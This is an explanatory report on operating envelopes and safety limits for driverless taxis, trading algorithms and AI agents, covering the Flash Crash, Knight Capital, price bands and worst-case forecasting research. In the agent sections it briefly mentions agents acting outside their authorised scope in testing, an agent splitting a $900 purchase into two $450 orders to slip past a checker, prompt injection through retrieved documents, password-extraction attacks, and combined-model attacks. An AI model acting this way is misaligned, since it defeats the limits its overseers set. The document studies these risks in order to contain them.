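Engineers have reached similar conclusions by studying accidents in complex systems. *Safer Complex Systems* (2020), a framework written by University of York engineers for the Engineering X programme, divides such systems into three layers. The technical layer includes the vehicle and its surroundings, the management layer coordinates the work, and the governance layer consists of the laws, standards and incentives that organisations work under. The framework includes measures for use during operation as well as design.

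In the freeway case, each of the three layers has a different possible repair. Waymo can improve how its software recognises cones. Its managers can require more evidence before they send taxis back to the freeways after an incident. The state can require road agencies and their contractors to publish every closure in a common digital format and keep it up to date. This requirement would help every company, and no developer can achieve the same result alone. But taxis could come to depend on the published list, and a taxi that trusted it could miss a closure that a crew set up in a hurry.

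Kalra and Paddock call for regulations that adapt, but they don't specify what should trigger a change. A regulator could set the triggers in advance, as a developer does with safety performance indicators. For example, the regulator might require a report within a day of one incursion into a closed lane, restrict driving near planned roadworks after two in a month, and bar the company's vehicles from freeways after a third that follows a software update. Companies would know the consequences, and the regulator would not have to argue about each incident from the beginning.

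Fixed triggers have drawbacks too. A company that knows a third incident will end its freeway access has a reason to describe that incident as something else, so the regulator needs access to the vehicles' records. Incident counts also have to be adjusted for mileage, or a large fleet with a low incident rate would lose freeway access sooner than a small one with a high rate. No list of triggers will include every danger, which is a reason to keep a general power like California's for unlisted hazards.

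## Operating envelopes for trading algorithms and AI agents

The operating envelope of a program that trades shares or orders supplies has to limit what the program may use, how much it may do and when it needs a person's approval, because it can't be defined by streets and weather as a driverless taxi's can. *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Romanova, 2024) applies SAE's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) to software that manages companies, where much of the envelope consists of laws, company rules and data sources.

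The table gives invented limits for a trading algorithm and for an AI agent that buys supplies for a hotel.

| What the envelope limits | Trading algorithm | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Two types of order | The ordering system, but not the payroll |
| Data | Prices less than a second old | Stock records and supplier catalogues |
| Counterparties | Three exchanges | Suppliers the hotel has approved |
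| Volume | 1,000 orders a minute | 20 orders a day |
| Spending | $2 million in open positions | $500 an order and $3,000 a week |
| Duration | Market hours | Two hours on any task |
| Authority | May trade, but may not change its own limits | May order, but needs a manager to sign a contract |

Some limits have to apply to totals. Without the weekly cap, the agent could place 20 permitted orders a day and spend $70,000 in a week. If it can start copies of itself, the cap has to cover the combined spending of the agent and its copies.

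### The Flash Crash

Automated trading had such limits before AI agents did. On 6 May 2010, an investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the European debt crisis had already put the market under stress.

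The algorithm had a limit based on volume but none based on price. Such a limit is based on the assumption that heavy trading means many people want to buy. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that in 14 seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, while their holdings rose by only about 200. Under the 9 per cent rule, the total volume of about 55,000 contracts would alone justify selling almost 5,000 more in the next minute, although the high-frequency traders had absorbed hardly any.

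Preliminary figures from the two American market regulators, CFTC and SEC (2010), show the S&P 500 down 4.35 per cent at 2.40 p.m. and 8.58 per cent a few minutes later. Many of the nearly 8,000 individual shares and funds traded that day fell by 5, 10 or even 15 per cent and then recovered within a short time, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

At 2.45 p.m., the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause at CME, the exchange where it trades, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that the pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough.

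The rebound began with the pause, which suggests that the pause helped, though prices might have turned anyway. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

An exchange can stop every participant at the same moment, whereas a taxi that stops in its lane still has traffic coming up behind it. But a pause on one exchange does not stop trading on the others. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require uniform price limits and similar pauses across all markets for shares and the futures based on them.

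### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading software of Knight Capital, an American broker, malfunctioned for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an incomplete update. A technician installing new code on eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once activated the old program, so orders carrying that signal started it again. The program divided each customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped after filling the original order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without retesting it, so the program kept sending orders.

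Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not connected it to any control that would stop orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have taken effect almost immediately.

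Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. Knight had no clear instructions for when to disconnect a failing system.

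Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, according to SEC (2013).

### Price bands, halts, order limits and stress tests

After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced price bands for individual stocks. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

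US regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. In 2010, a halt required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, so trading continued during the Flash Crash, when the Dow fell 9.16 per cent. Under the current rule, which would have halted trading that day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

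Order limits apply before a trade reaches the market. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires each broker to set its own credit or capital thresholds in advance and to block orders that exceed them, as well as orders that appear erroneous or duplicated. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule.

The European Union requires firms to stress-test their trading systems every year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test shows whether a system can handle a busier day, but Knight might well have passed it, because its fault depended on which server received an order, not on how many orders arrived. A reverse stress test that started from a ruinous loss would have been more likely to reveal that the $2 million limit was not connected to the order system.

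Later shocks tested the price bands and the market-wide halts. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses in fewer than 500 stocks and funds. Pausing one mispriced stock gives traders time to correct its price. When hundreds of pauses overlap, traders have trouble valuing a fund because they can't see current prices for the shares it holds. Like remote assistance in the San Francisco blackout, the price bands were better suited to isolated failures than to a common-cause shock.

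In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7 per cent rule halted the American stock market on four days. The S&P 500 closed 12 per cent down on 16 March despite the halt, but on 18 March it closed about 5 per cent down, above the level that had triggered the halt. It is hard to know whether the halts reduced the losses, because there were only four and there was no comparable market without them. But the rule operated as written in a crisis its designers had not foreseen, because it depended on the size of the fall, whatever the cause.

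### A mission envelope for AI agents

An AI agent combines a language model with tools, memory and software that lets it take many steps towards a goal. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing tests can justify confidence in agents that help commanders plan and coordinate operations. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents. One is that testers know a system's inputs in advance.

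The paper concludes that developers cannot currently support a broad claim that such an agent is safe, but may be able to support narrower claims. One is that the agent can be trusted within a bounded mission envelope, meaning only for a stated role and context. Using a method borrowed from the operational design domain (ODD), testers declare the conditions in which the agent will work, sample scenarios from them, and report how much of the declared range they covered.

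The analogy holds for the agent's role and permissions. A developer can specify that an agent may advise but not give orders, and can limit its database access to an approved list, as in a restrictive ODD.

Richard and colleagues name two weaknesses in the analogy with driving. Driving conditions such as weather, road type and speed are fairly easy to state in advance, while those of a military operation are not. A military agent also faces an enemy who can learn its limits and try to push it past them, whereas the amount of rain does not depend on the limit a developer has chosen.

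The agent also chooses which sources to consult, so testers cannot fix all of its inputs beforehand. A document it retrieves may contain hidden instructions that the model follows. Its set of tools can grow after approval. Permission to use a general tool such as a web browser also allows a huge range of untested actions, the same problem that the broad category "vehicles" creates in an ODD.

Sorting actions into categories doesn't solve this. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to reassign the unit that shields the main force, an hour before that force advances. Both are reassignments, so a tester who samples one case might check the harmless one and miss the disastrous one.

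Some limits are precise enough for software to enforce. A checker can inspect each action before the agent takes it and block any that breaks a rule, much like the monitor in runtime assurance. This works for "no order above $500", but not for "follow the commander's intent", which is too vague to check. Even a precise rule can fail to serve its purpose. The hotel's agent could split a $900 purchase into two $450 orders, and both would pass.

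Test results can also go out of date even when the software stays the same, because an agent's memory changes its behaviour. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and periodically giving it a sample of the working agent's inputs. If the two begin to respond differently, the old results may no longer apply. They also recommend deciding in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for renewing it.

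Approving each agent separately does not show that they are safe together. In an experiment the paper cites, an attacker obtained unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by using either one alone.

These conclusions come mostly from reasoning about agents' properties and the tests' assumptions. Richard and colleagues did not test any agents, and they relied on public documents, so they may have missed better methods in classified programmes. Still, AI developers reported in 2026 that agents under test had acted on systems outside their authorised scope. An agent's envelope therefore has to apply during testing as well as afterwards.

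### Forecasting an agent's worst failure

An agent tested on 1,000 cases may go on to handle a million real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proposes training AI models so that their worst failures in use are easier to forecast from a small test.

They build on a forecasting method by Erik Jones and colleagues, which resembles predicting collisions from near misses. Each test case receives a score for how close the system came to failure. If S(τ) is the share of cases that score above τ, the method assumes that among the highest scores

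log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

This is a straight line, with a and b fitted to the data. Suppose one case in 100 scores above 4 and one in 1,000 scores above 5. Each extra point makes a case ten times rarer, so the line predicts that one in 100,000 will score above 7. If the agent fails above 7, a million uses should produce about ten failures, although a test of 1,000 cases would probably contain none. A developer could use this estimate to limit how many tasks the agent may perform before its next review.

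The forecast fails if the small test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of case. Suppose one request in 50,000 belongs to a kind that always scores 12. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98 per cent chance of including none of these, in which case the line will not reflect them and the forecast will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on real user messages marked as toxic. For all eleven language models they examined, the forecast was below the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

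To fix this, they change the model and keep the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of cases at random into a small test set and a larger set that represents real use. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

In one experiment, researchers told a small language model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. They trained the model on attempts to extract 33 passwords and tested it on seven others, using 44 prompts to forecast the worst result among 891. Very strong attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so the 44 usually included none. This training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell almost eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error by a factor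 of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

The other main experiment used a simulated agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, which appear only in rare layouts. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent only to perform well. After a further statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 with the new training and 26 with the performance-only training.

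Making a system more predictable can make it less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without a safeguard and without reshuffling the cases, its forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages.

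The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the new cases were always of the same kinds as the training cases. The results support forecasts about rare examples of known kinds of failure, but they offer little protection against kinds that were missing from the training cases.

### Systems that improve through shocks

*Position*, the paper that defines black swans through a robustness gap, argues that they are inevitable in complex AI systems. It calls for systems to be "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that grow stronger when exposed to shocks. An antifragile system handles the next shock better, whereas a robust system withstands a shock and a resilient one recovers from it.

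The formal definition uses the robustness gap, which is how much worse the agent's chosen plan performs in the real world than the best possible plan. As people discover new dangers, they update the model, and *Position* averages the gap over all the updates so far. A system is antifragile if this average falls over time and fragile if it rises.

*Position* shows that agents can make catastrophic mistakes, but not that they inevitably will. The theorem it adapts proves only that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken model whose best plan is catastrophic. *Position* also argues that some experts must be wrong about extreme risks because they disagree, but the people who are wrong need not be the ones who built the system. It argues more persuasively that an agent which treats a danger as impossible will not correct the mistake by training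 on more of the same data.

The definition is also a flawed measure of progress. Suppose a system's gap is 20 in the first year, 2 in each of the next three, and 5 in the fifth. The average falls every year, from 20 to 11, 8, 6.5 and 6.2, so the system counts as antifragile even though its gap more than doubled in the fifth year. A developer would do better to report the latest gaps as well as the average. Nobody can measure the true gap, because that would require a complete model of the real world. *Position* allows a comparison with the best model people can build, but this leaves out any danger nobody knows about.

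The definition also leaves out who is harmed by the failures a developer learns from. A developer whose system injures a stranger every year could satisfy it if the gap kept shrinking. *Position* addresses this in its ethical advice, which recommends simulations and small trials, and calls for users' consent and a fallback when a test has to be live. But users' consent does not cover bystanders. Knight bore most of its own loss, but its error also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

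Learning from one shock may not help with the next. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight restricted the hours of the system involved, changed how that system responded to trades, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had not considered more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system. Ten months later, a different system sent erroneous orders, and Knight lost about 60 times as much.

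The market-wide halt carried over better to a different kind of shock. Regulators revised it after a crash that they blamed on an algorithm, and it operated again in a pandemic. The halt responds to any large enough fall in prices, whatever the cause, while Knight's repairs covered one cause of erroneous orders. After a shock, a developer should therefore repair the specific fault and also add a limit that would have contained similar damage from a different cause. For the hotel's purchasing agent, that limit could be a weekly spending cap that the ordering system enforces regardless of why the agent is buying.
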